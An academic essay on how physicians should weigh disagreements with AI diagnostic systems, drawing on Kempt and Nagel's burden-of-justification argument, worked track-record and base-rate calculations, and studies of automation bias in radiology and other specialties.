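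Kempt and Nagel could reply that they are describing how physicians ought to resolve a disagreement, and that the first physician can at least phone a colleague and ask. That seems right, and it is a real difference between a colleague and an image classifier, but it does not show that an opinion without reasons should count for little. Christensen imagines two people who can see at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime but cannot say how. Both are extremely and equally accurate. When they disagree about a number, each should become less confident, although neither can offer the other a reason. Kelly compares other people's judgments to litmus paper. A red strip is evidence of acid because the two reliably occur together, and he thinks a weather forecaster's prediction is evidence of rain for a similar reason.

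Kempt and Nagel reject a similar proposal by Braun and colleagues, under which a differing second opinion is simply more evidence for the physician to weigh, whether it comes from a human or a machine. They argue that physicians treat a second opinion as an equal's assessment. Physicians may think of one another this way, but that leaves open how much a reliable system's output should change a physician's mind.

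Kempt and Nagel also offer an analogy in which a physician asks a colleague for a second opinion because of the colleague's excellent record. The colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that the first physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But the first physician was going to be responsible for the final diagnosis anyway, and she would be foolish to disregard what the colleague had concluded. If the colleague had left a page of notes explaining the diagnosis, she could check them against the patient's record and might well be justified in adopting it. The accident seems to deprive her mainly of the colleague's explanation.

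### Systems that argue back

Kempt and Nagel give two grounds for saying that a system neither gives reasons nor responds to them. First, a neural network finds correlations and offers no causal account of the disease. Explanation techniques such as LIME, which summarises the features that most influenced an output, get fairly close to reasons. But the physician has to interpret the summary with her own assumptions, so in effect she supplies the reasons herself. Second, the system reacts only to data, whatever argument she presents. If she could adjust its settings, she might keep doing so until it gave the answer she expected, and it would no longer be a check on her.

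This describes the mammogram system well but fits a large language model less well, because such a model can list the findings behind its diagnosis, explain why it ranks another disease lower, and change the ranking when the physician mentions a symptom it had not been given.

One objection is that the written explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the diagnosis. But Kempt and Nagel do not expect physicians to report their "mental pathways" either. They describe experts as explaining a diagnosis by citing evidence and medical theory. A model's explanation that cites the right findings and theory would seem to give reasons in this sense, and the physician can check them.

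It is harder to establish that a model responds to reasons. A good colleague changes her mind in response to good arguments but not bad ones. *In AI we trust?*, an article on consultation in medicine, warns that a model's answer may change with the wording of the question or with a new version of the model. If a model changes its answer whenever a physician objects, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and she could keep arguing until it confirmed what she already believed, which would be the same problem as with the adjustable settings. A hospital could test for this by having physicians challenge the model on cases with known diagnoses, using bad arguments against its correct answers and good arguments against its wrong ones, and counting how often it changed its answer in each group.

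So the third premise is no longer true of every diagnostic system. It probably still holds for the radiologist's software. A language model attached to it could write a paragraph about the flagged area, but if a separate image network had produced the flag, the paragraph would only be an interpretation of it. The premise looks doubtful for a system like Microsoft's simulated panel, which works through histories and test results in words. But unlike a colleague, even that system cannot take responsibility for its advice, a difference that matters to Kempt and Nagel.

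### The case for deferring to the system

If an output can count as evidence even when the system gives no reasons, a very accurate system might deserve more weight than the physician's own judgment. Pozzi and colleagues discuss two versions of this idea. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that when a system is better at diagnosis than a physician, she will adopt its diagnosis if she fulfils her duty to believe what is best supported. This makes them uneasy because they think it conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They also allow that a physician's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system, but calling this an excuse assumes that she should normally follow it.

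Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and a system that classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. They think it is hard for the dermatologist to know how much weight to give the output without knowing how the system reached it. Deferring to the system still seems reasonable to them, because its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several expert clinicians.

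Consulting a system that has learned from several experts is different from consulting the experts themselves, though. Christensen imagines a diner whose 17 companions, all excellent at arithmetic, agree on a figure different from his. He should give up his own figure, because they are very unlikely to have all made the same mistake. A network that has learned from 17 dermatologists gives only one answer. If the dermatologists shared a blind spot, the network has probably learned it, and it may have added errors of its own.

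Durán and Jongsma (2021), as Pozzi and colleagues present their view, suggest that signs of a system's reliability can justify a physician in believing its output even if nobody can explain how the system produced it. Medicine sometimes works this way already, and Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that physicians prescribe drugs whose effects are known largely from correlations. But they would answer that an appeal to reliability is again a global argument and leaves this particular disagreement unexplained.

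Pozzi and colleagues object to deference partly because they think the literature often exaggerates how well AI performs in practice. This objection is less persuasive after the 2026 results for Microsoft's system, though those came from simulated cases. They also argue that accuracy is only one consideration, alongside the physician's tacit knowledge, the patient's account of the illness and the risks the patient is willing to take. This argument is strong for treatment decisions like Dr. Parker's but weaker for a yes-or-no question such as whether a lesion is malignant, where tacit knowledge is useful only if it makes the answer more accurate.

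Another question is how complete the deference should be. Keren (2007), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, holds that an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. If the radiologist treated the system as an authority in this sense, she would set aside her own reading of the image and everything the patient had told her. Pozzi and colleagues think neither the physician nor the system should have that status, since each may have evidence the other lacks.

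Elga's account of complete deference is less drastic. He holds that someone who defers completely to an adviser, whom he calls a "guru", should believe what the guru would believe if the guru also had that person's extra evidence. So even a radiologist who trusted the system completely should not just copy its output if she had relevant information that it lacked. She would have to estimate what its output would have been with that information.

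### What a track record is worth

Kempt and Nagel dismiss track records as too general, while the case for deference relies on them. A simple calculation shows how much a physician can learn from track records about a particular disagreement.

A physician and a system each answer yes or no to the same diagnostic question. The physician is right 80 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Among 100 patients:

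- Both are right about 72 (0.8 × 0.9).
- Only the system is right about 18 (0.2 × 0.9).
- Only the physician is right about 8 (0.8 × 0.1).
- Both are wrong about 2 (0.2 × 0.1).

They disagree about 26 patients, and the system is right about 18 of those, or 69 percent. In general, if the physician is right with probability *p* and the system with probability *s*,

P(system right | they disagree) = *s*(1 − *p*) / (*s*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *s*))

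When the physician disagrees with the system, the chance that it is right is therefore lower than its overall rate of 90 percent. Most of its correct diagnoses are ones she agrees with, and when they agree, they are right about 97 percent of the time.

Still, 69 percent is well above half, which supports deferring to the system. This holds even if their errors are not independent. If the same difficult images mislead both, so that both are wrong for 6 patients in 100 instead of 2, the system alone is right for 14 patients and the physician alone for 4, and the system's share of the disagreements rises to 78 percent. On a yes-or-no question, the side that is more accurate overall is always right in more than half of the disagreements.

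A system that is more accurate overall may still be less accurate than the physician for some patients, perhaps those whose condition was rare in the training data. If the physician is right 85 percent of the time in such a group and the system 70 percent, and their errors are independent, the system alone is right in about 10.5 percent of cases and the physician alone in about 25.5 percent. The system is therefore right in only about 29 percent of their disagreements.

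Such a group can easily go unnoticed in the overall figures. Suppose it makes up 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and the system is right about 70 of them and 830 of the other 900. A physician who always followed the system would be right about 900 patients. If she instead relied on her own judgment in this group and was right about 85 of the 100, while following the system for everyone else, she would be right about 915.

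The direction of the disagreement can matter even more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer. The physician again correctly judges 80 percent of the women with cancer and 80 percent of those without, and the system correctly judges 90 percent of each group. (A real radiologist would raise far fewer false alarms.) Within each group, their errors are independent.

| Disagreement | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | System right |
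|---|---|---|---|
| System says cancer, physician says normal | 18 | 792 | 2% |
| Physician says cancer, system says normal | 8 | 1,782 | more than 99% |
| All disagreements | 26 | 2,574 | 69% |

The 69 percent is an average of two very different situations. When the system flags a mammogram that the physician reads as normal, the physician is nearly always right, even though the system is more accurate overall. This is because cancer is rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 women without symptoms. The physician should still consider the flag, because a woman in the first row has about a 2.2 percent chance of cancer, compared with 1 percent before anyone looked at her image. Whether that justifies another test depends on the threshold.

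These results fit Elga's own formulation of the equal weight view, which *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes. On that formulation, a person's confidence in a disputed claim should match how likely she would have thought she was to be right, before the disagreement, if one arose in these circumstances. The radiologist should therefore ask who would probably be right if she and the system disagreed about this kind of patient and in this direction. Kempt and Nagel are right that an overall record can mislead her about a particular case. But they go too far in saying that track records do not apply to particular disagreements, because a record for similar disagreements is good evidence about this one.

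Such a record may be hard to get. If a hospital has seen only 20 disagreements in some group and the system was right in 6 of them, the true rate at which it is right could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. A physician may also be tempted to pick whichever group favours her. Christensen's demand for independent reasons helps guard against this. The radiologist may give her own reading extra weight because the patient has a breast implant and the developers tested the system on few women with implants. But she may not do so on the grounds that the system performs badly on ordinary dense tissue if her only evidence that this is ordinary dense tissue is the disputed reading.

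## Who has to justify the decision

Suppose diagnostic software flags an area on a mammogram, but the radiologist reads it as ordinary dense tissue and decides against a biopsy. The patient knows about the flag and asks the radiologist to explain her decision. The radiologist can explain what makes the area look like ordinary tissue, but not what made the software flag it. Whether her answer is incomplete depends on what she owes the patient. The literature tends to call this obligation a "burden of proof", a phrase with several meanings.

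### Three burdens

A burden of proof can be a duty to have good evidence. A physician should be only as confident in a diagnosis as the evidence allows, and she can meet or fail this duty without speaking to anyone. The burden can also be a duty to give reasons to other people, such as the patient, a colleague or the hospital. In court, the burden is a party's duty to prove its claim, and in a negligence case the patient normally bears it.

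A physician can meet one of these duties and fail another. If the radiologist studied the area carefully, she has good evidence, but telling the patient only that computers are often wrong is a poor explanation. If she barely looked, her evidence is poor even if she later invents a convincing account. Either way, a patient who sued would still have to prove negligence.

The ethics debate is mainly about giving reasons. Kempt and Nagel hold that a physician who rejects a second opinion must be able to justify doing so. They set legal liability aside, though they think the ethical arguments may eventually change the law. Jongsma and Sand would rather call the duty a "burden for justification" than a burden of proof. Their term is better, because "proof" suggests that the radiologist has to show that the system is wrong. In a faultless disagreement, nobody can show that before the outcome is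 clear, and often not afterwards either.

### How the burden shifts to the physician

Kempt and Nagel's argument has five steps:

1. The physician-in-charge must answer for the final diagnosis.
2. She may not dismiss a credible contrary opinion without giving reasons, whether or not that opinion is correct.
3. When the contrary opinion comes from a colleague, the two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide to gather more evidence.
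4. An opaque system gives her no reasons to rebut and does not respond to hers.
5. She therefore owes a justification for rejecting the system's output that she may be unable to give.

She does not escape the problem by following the system, since she would then be adopting a diagnosis that she cannot confirm.

Kempt and Nagel think that when a physician-in-charge disagrees with a colleague, both have to justify their diagnoses. They describe the two physicians as being in an "epistemic equilibrium". A system that replaces the colleague can't be asked for reasons, so the burden of explaining the disagreement shifts entirely to the physician-in-charge.

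The conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because a patient who asks "why?" is asking both why the radiologist thinks the area is dense tissue and why she thinks the flag is wrong. The radiologist can answer the first question in full. She may be able to answer the second from past cases, even though she cannot point to a flaw in the system's reasoning. In the screening example above, only about 2 percent of the women whom the system flagged and the physician read as normal had cancer. A radiologist with such a record could tell the patient that flags like this one are nearly always false alarms, and that the remaining risk is too low to justify a biopsy. The argument is strongest when no such record exists, or when the flag is based on radiomic measurements that she cannot see in the image.

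### Shadow expertise

Kempt and colleagues say the system brings a "shadow expertise" into the clinic. The physician must take responsibility for her errors, but she competes with a machine that has some of an expert's standing and cannot take responsibility for its own. If she wrongly overrules it, the record will show that the system had given her the correct diagnosis.

Kempt and colleagues worry that physicians will become reluctant to propose "risky" diagnoses, those of comparatively rare diseases. A physician might suspect a rare disease that is worth a blood test even at a probability of 10 percent. If the system names a common disease instead, she has to defend a suspicion that will be wrong nine times out of ten. If physicians keep such suspicions to themselves, the system could make diagnosis worse.

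Kempt and colleagues see the same pressure in proposals to fit a system to the individual physician, which they attribute to Kompa and colleagues (2021) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). They describe a system that offers a diagnosis only if its confidence is, on average, significantly higher than that physician's success rate for the disease. They think this shifts the burden substantially towards the physician.

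A calculation with invented numbers supports them. Suppose a physician correctly judges whether a patient has disease A in 85 percent of cases and disease B in 60 percent. The system is right in 75 percent of cases for both, and its errors are independent of hers. By the formula for track records given earlier, the system would be right in about 35 percent of their disagreements about A and 67 percent of those about B. A system fitted to her record would offer no diagnosis for A, so she would never see the disagreements in which she was probably right. It would contradict her only about B, and each time she would know that her record on this disease is worse than the system's. Anyone who later reviewed her decision would know that too.

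The patients might still be better off. The system would contradict the physician less often, and the contradictions that remained would deserve more of her attention. Mozannar and Sontag's title includes the phrase "learning to defer to an expert", which suggests that the aim is as much to leave cases to the physician as to correct her.

A more practical difficulty is the small number of cases, which also limits records of disagreements. A physician may have judged only a few possible cases of a rare disease, so the comparison would be least reliable for the diseases that most worry Kempt and colleagues.

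### Whether anything shifts at all

*Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues, 2020) describes clinical decisions as complex choices made with imperfect evidence and little time. According to Kempt and colleagues, a related paper by the same group calls "conflicting diagnoses" a misnomer. Most clinical situations have no single correct way forward, and most diagnoses are judgments of relative certainty based on the available evidence and theories. Physicians have always weighed such judgments against each other and taken responsibility for the result. On this view, a system gives the physician one more judgment to weigh but doesn't change the physician's task or who has to justify the decision.

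The point about certainty seems right. In the worked example above, the physician put the probability of cancer at 14 percent and the system's output corresponded to 47 percent. Labeling these estimates "no cancer" and "cancer" would be misleading, because both are uncertain. But they fall on opposite sides of the 20 percent threshold for biopsy, so they lead to different decisions about whether to do one, and the physician has to justify that decision.

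Kempt and colleagues reply that physicians will perceive such cases as disagreements whatever philosophers call them, and that how people perceive a machine affects which norms they expect to apply to it. A clinic's rules should therefore take perceived disagreements into account. This is a good reason for a hospital to plan for them, but it does not show that the physician owes anyone a justification, because people can feel a need to explain themselves even when they don't owe an explanation.

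Before the hospital installed the system, the patient's file contained only the physician's reading of the mammogram. Now it also contains the system's contradictory reading, and the patient can ask why the physician rejected it. Braun's group is right that the physician still has to justify the decision and needs the same skills to do so, but she now has more to explain.

Their denial may also be narrower than it sounds. According to Kempt and colleagues, the same group worries that hospitals will measure a physician's expertise against the machine's instead of treating the machine as an addition to it.

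### Whether agreement needs justifying too

Kempt and Nagel think the burden of justification arises only when opinions differ. If the second opinion matches the first, they write, the physician "has no reason to assume they could be mistaken". Jongsma and Sand argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement.

They point out that a physician who asks for a second opinion already has to explain why she was unsure, why she chose this colleague, and what she learned from the consultation, whatever the colleague says. Agreement also needs its own justification each time, because two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. Physicians find out how good a colleague's judgment is by exchanging reasons, so they have to keep re-establishing their standing as experts. They cannot exchange reasons with an opaque system, whether or not its diagnosis matches theirs.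 A physician who does not want to treat a match naively as confirmation must therefore be able to say why the system's output confirms her view.

The German Medical Association's ethics commission (Zentrale Ethikkommission) notes in *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) that when studies compare systems with physicians, a match between the two does not show that a treatment decision is right, since both may be wrong. It also notes that a mismatch does not show that the physician treated the patient wrongly.

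The value of an agreement depends on what the two sides agree about. In the earlier screening example of 10,000 women, the agreements divide as follows.

| Both say | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 7,128 | more than 99.9% |
| Cancer | 72 | 198 | 27% |

When the physician's and the system's assessments are both "normal", they are almost certainly right, but when both are "cancer", they are wrong nearly three times out of four, because cancer is so rare among these women. A physician who relied on this agreement to tell a woman she had cancer would be making a serious mistake, so Kempt and Nagel's claim that agreement gives the physician no reason for doubt is too strong.

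Agreement and disagreement are still not fully symmetrical. A physician has the same duty to have good evidence whether she agrees or disagrees with the system. She also has a duty to give reasons in both cases, but this is easier when she agrees, because she can present her own reasons and has no contrary reading to account for. A rule that treated the two alike would also create a great deal of extra work, as Jongsma and Sand acknowledge.

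They add that opacity matters less when the features a system uses have a well-understood connection with the disease, as with the appearance of a skin lesion. By that standard, an agreement based on radiomic texture measurements would need more justification than one based on a visible mole.

### Departing from a better system

The burden may belong on the physician if the system is better at diagnosis than she is, although all these arguments treat it as a problem. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch compare her to a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan and should adopt an expert's opinion, because the expert knows more and is more often right. They argue that a system that outperforms the expert in both respects takes over the expert's role. This argument is the basis of the duty to defer described earlier.

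A default duty to follow the system implies that a physician who departs from it needs a good reason, although Bjerring and Busch do not frame this as a burden of justification. They allow that there are some good reasons, for example that patients may have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis.

Their own main example shows that a physician who follows the system also has something to justify. A network trained on the data of millions of patients estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92 percent risk of an aggressive breast cancer. It relies on hundreds of variables, and nobody can explain why they are associated with the disease. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and her physician cannot tell her. In a second version of the case, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above the treatment that Mary would prefer. The physician can describe the side effects of each option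 but cannot explain why Mary's choice scores so badly. A physician who follows the network acts on the best evidence but still fails to give Mary the reasons she needs.

The physician could tell Mary that the network is very accurate, but Bjerring and Busch doubt that this would be even minimally informative. They contrast it with prescribing a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, where the physician can at least describe the trial participants and results. This contrast seems overdrawn, because if the system was properly tested, the physician could also tell Mary how many women the developers tested it on and how many of those with a score near 92 percent went on to develop cancer. That would give Mary a reason to believe the figure, though it would not explain why she in particular is at risk. The German medical students interviewed for *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*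 also regarded scientific proof of benefit as the most important starting point for using such systems.

Bjerring and Busch assume that the system is superior, but the track-record calculations showed that this may not hold for a particular disagreement. It seems more reasonable to place the heavier burden of justification on whoever goes against the side with the better record in similar disagreements. In the screening example, that is the person who wants to act on a flag that the radiologist has rejected. In the difficult journal cases used to test Microsoft's system, it would be a generalist who overrules the system, since generalists were right less than half as often as the system.

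### "On ethical grounds, not on epistemic ones"

Kempt and colleagues appear to contradict themselves about whether the burden of justification shifts to physicians. In their main argument, they accept that it does, but "on ethical grounds, not on epistemic ones". But in their conclusion, they describe their account as "not shifting the burden of justification towards physicians".

Kempt and colleagues accept a shift in the burden of justification because being in charge does not entitle a physician to ignore evidence. If a system's diagnosis is at least minimally reasonable, she needs a reason to reject it, even if she is willing to take full responsibility for wrongly rejecting it. Similarly, a judge has the authority to decide a case but still has to give reasons for the decision. Kempt and colleagues can therefore consistently hold that a physician may reject a system's recommendation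 but needs reasons to do so.

The contradiction about the burden is harder to resolve. The most plausible solution is to read "epistemic grounds" as a presumption that the system is right, which would require the physician to show that it had erred. On ethical grounds, she owes reasons simply because she is responsible for a patient and has been given relevant evidence. The conclusion would then mean only that the system's output creates no presumption against her. This reading fits their remark that rejecting a system's diagnosis without adequate reasons is as problematic as rejecting a colleague's, since a colleague's contrary opinion does not oblige her to prove the colleague wrong either.

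On this reading, the two statements are compatible, but the conclusion is badly worded because it denies a shift in the same burden that the main argument says has shifted. The reading also makes the original burden-shifting argument much weaker. The radiologist could write in the file that she examined the flagged area again, that it has not changed since the previous mammogram, and that she advises routine screening. This would show that she took the flag seriously and had a reason for her decision. It would not explain why the network flagged the area, but she was never required to explain that.

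The physician's duty to give reasons may be purely ethical, but how good her reasons must be depends on the evidence, including how often the system has been right in such disagreements. If it is right in 2 percent of them, a second careful look is probably enough. If it is right in 90 percent, "I looked again and still see dense tissue" is a poor reason for sending the patient home.

The need for justification should also depend on what is at stake. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that the ethical burden grows with the influence of the AI system and how irreversible the consequences are. A physician who rejects a flag and repeats the scan in three months would then need less justification than one who removes a breast, whether or not the system recommended the operation.

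Other people hold much of the information a physician needs to justify her decision. She can explain what she saw in the image, but the developer knows which patients the system was tested on, and only the hospital can keep a record of past disagreements. The Zentrale Ethikkommission says that physicians must check whether a system's recommendations are plausible, and must check more carefully the harder it is to trace how a recommendation came about. It also warns that physicians' final responsibility must not place the entire burden on individuals, and it assigns duties to hospitals, manufacturers, specialist societies and legislators. If a hospital's software lets physicians accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation for rejecting it, the hospital unintentionally adds to the burden on physicians who disagree, whether or not the ethical arguments support doing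 so.

### How clinicians experience the burden

In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used imaging technology with AI tools. One dermatologist said that when technology improves and a physician does not use it, "you have to say why not". On this view, physicians must justify leaving the tool switched off, even though it has given no result for them to disagree with.

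Others seemed to feel little pressure. A second dermatologist would treat the system's output like a colleague's opinion, and would still remove a suspicious lesion that the system classified as benign. That decision is easier to defend than our radiologist's rejection of an alarm, because the dermatologist is being more cautious than the system. A third dermatologist had stopped using a tool that marks skin changes because "it circles so many things", and apparently no longer found its alarms credible enough to need a response.

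Many of the clinicians interviewed consulted the system after making up their minds and enjoyed seeing it agree. One said that whenever they thought a lesion was benign, AI "reassures my decision". The experienced clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues quote welcome agreement as support and do not mention having to justify it, which is the attitude Jongsma and Sand warn against.

Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family physicians from one American health system about hypothetical cases. The interviews took place in early 2022, before most physicians had much experience with such tools, so the physicians were describing expectations more than practice. One family physician imagined a system flagging a patient as a suicide risk, and wondered whether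 the flag would create liability if the physician talked to the patient, judged that there was no immediate danger, and the patient later died by suicide. A psychiatrist thought trusting the machine would be no safer, because if the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

These physicians expected to answer for the decision whether or not they followed the system. The physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* likewise held themselves accountable for decisions made with systems they did not fully control. The patients in that study wanted a clearly identifiable human decision-maker.

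Another family physician in Stroud and colleagues' study described the more comfortable situation, when the system agrees with the doctor. Some patients suspect that a doctor just wants to order more tests, and this physician could show them the computer's warning as evidence that the concern was not only the doctor's own.

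## What physicians do when a system contradicts them

Kempt and colleagues predict that diagnostic systems will change physicians' behaviour in two ways. First, physicians will become reluctant to propose their own diagnoses, especially of rare diseases. Second, they will look at the system's diagnosis before forming their own and then simply confirm it, so no disagreement occurs. The system would in effect replace their expertise.

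Kempt and colleagues offer no data for either prediction, but both are testable. To test for reluctance, researchers have to look at what physicians propose when they know a system will check them. To test the second prediction, researchers can vary whether the physician or the system judges first, and see whether physicians who start from the system's answer still notice when it is wrong. Most studies measure what physicians do after a system contradicts them, which is simpler.

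### A study of ear images

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 physicians (three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents) to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. For each image they chose between chronic otitis media (visible as a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with a deep learning system's answer shown. The system gave no probability, heat map or explanation. It was right about 95 of the 100 images.

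With the system, accuracy rose from 78.7 to 89.7 percent among the professors, from 65.0 to 93.8 percent among the senior residents, and from 54.4 to 86.6 percent among the junior residents. No group did as well as the system alone.

The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. In 79.2 percent of these cases, their second diagnosis matched the system's, which Yi and colleagues count as accepting its answer. The final diagnosis was right in 95.9 percent of the cases where clinicians accepted the system's answer and 31.7 percent of those where they rejected it.

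| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the system's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 | 499 of 1,300 |
| Accepted the system's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 155 | 181 | 384 |
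| Errors introduced | 15 | 11 | 20 | 46 |

The clinicians corrected more than eight errors for each one they introduced. The system did not cause most of the 46 new errors. In 33 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis had been right and had matched the system's, but the clinician read the same image differently three months later. The other 13 occurred after the system contradicted the clinician.

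The published counts also show roughly how often clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis when the system contradicted them. Because the system was wrong about only five images, the clinician's first answer can have been right in only 41 to 46 of the 499 conflicts. Clinicians abandoned the right answer in 13 of those, or about three in ten. When the system was right, they accepted its answer about 85 percent of the time. They could therefore tell to some extent, from the image alone, whether the system was right.

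Yi and colleagues suspect that the system may have misled even the professors, who on second reading found disease in some ears they had correctly classified as "neither". The counts offer little support for this, since at most two of the professors' 15 new errors could have come after the system contradicted them.

The design has other weaknesses. The reading with the system always came second, so learning or memory may explain some of the improvement. The clinicians also spent a median of only three seconds on each image and had no patient to examine.

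Two experienced otologists had labelled every image independently, and the researchers discarded any image on which the two differed. This removed the cases of faultless disagreement, in which a clinician and a system might both have had a defensible answer. Nearly every remaining conflict involved an error, usually the clinician's, so the 79.2 percent mainly measures how often clinicians accepted corrections.

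### Following wrong advice

The system in the ear study, developed by researchers at a Seoul hospital, was rarely wrong. Researchers have deliberately given physicians wrong advice to see whether they would follow that too.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong on 30 percent of mammograms, so the experiment is better evidence of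 how strongly a suggestion can influence radiologists than of how often one would mislead them at work.

Language models can have a similar effect. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free answers, and the other received answers with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted the model, and those who received the flawed answers reasoned significantly worse. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* stresses that using the model was voluntary. The course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

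Information about a particular answer seems to matter more. In a similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, which gave seriously wrong advice on three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

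The form of an explanation can also make wrong advice more or less persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. The first group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The list did not clearly improve accuracy.

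When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 30 percent of their answers. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave the wrong one at the top in 63 to 80 percent of their answers, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets radiologists find the faulty step, while a list of five looks complete and discourages them from considering other diagnoses.

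These percentages depend on very few cases. GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four of the 20 patients when it gave its reasoning and seven when it gave a list, and they were not all the same patients. A match also does not prove that GPT-4 influenced the radiologist, who might have made the same mistake unaided. Still, it is surprising that the list did worst, because physicians usually regard a list of candidate diagnoses as a safeguard against settling on one too early.

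Time pressure seems to make deference worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants' judgments shifted towards the system's predictions, accurate or not, and shifted further when participants had to hurry.

### Rejecting good advice

Physicians also reject advice they should have taken. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists assessing chest X-rays gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, a tendency known as "automation neglect".

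In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the system was right in about 67 percent of its disagreements with junior residents, and in most of those cases the resident had missed a cancer. It was right in about 55 percent of its disagreements with consultants. Yet readers agreed with the system only slightly more when they had its help. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the junior residents' agreement with it rose from 0.54 to 0.60 and the consultants' from 0.66 to 0.71. Neither change was statistically significant.

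Experience appears to reduce the influence of both good and bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants who reported more experience relied less on the system, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to disregard accurate advice. Similarly, the Seoul professors rejected the system's answer about twice as often as the senior residents did, and more than half of those rejections were wrong.

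Rejection can also be the right response, particularly when physicians use a system on patients unlike those it was built for. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a system on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the system in 86 situations and were right in 76, including 52 in which the system had missed a fracture. Because these results are for a majority, they don't justify the same confidence in a single radiologist's judgment.

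Whether physicians defer too much or too little depends on the system, the patients and the physician's own skill, as well as the acceptance rate. An 80 percent acceptance rate would be too low for the Seoul system and far too high for the fracture system in cases where most radiologists disagreed with it.

### Conflicts in routine care

Physicians in an experiment know that their mistakes won't harm patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead studied hospital records from ordinary work, covering 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. In the first year with the embolism system, radiologists rejected 30 percent of its flags. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, and the rate stayed at about that level. When the system found no embolism, they disagreed in 2 to 3 percent of cases throughout.

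The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open. The answer depends on how many flags were false. Suppose 15 percent of the patients scanned have an embolism, and the system has 88 percent sensitivity and 86 percent specificity, the averages the paper cites for programs of this kind. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 132 with an embolism and 119 without. Nearly half the flags would be false, and radiologists who rejected only 12 percent of all flags would accept dozens of false alarms. The fall in the rejection rate from 30 to 12 percent would then suggest automation bias. If the specificity were 98 percent, only 17 of 149 flags would be false. Rejecting 12 percent would be about right, and the fall would suggest learning.

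Averages also hide large differences between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected half the flags and others almost none. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the system's alerts, a rough measure of attention, agreed with 91 percent of its embolism flags. Agreement was 81 percent both for those who did this with only 8 percent of alerts and for those who did it with 45 percent. These two groups may have rejected the same share of flags for different reasons, the first because they were ignoring the system and the second because they were examining it closely.

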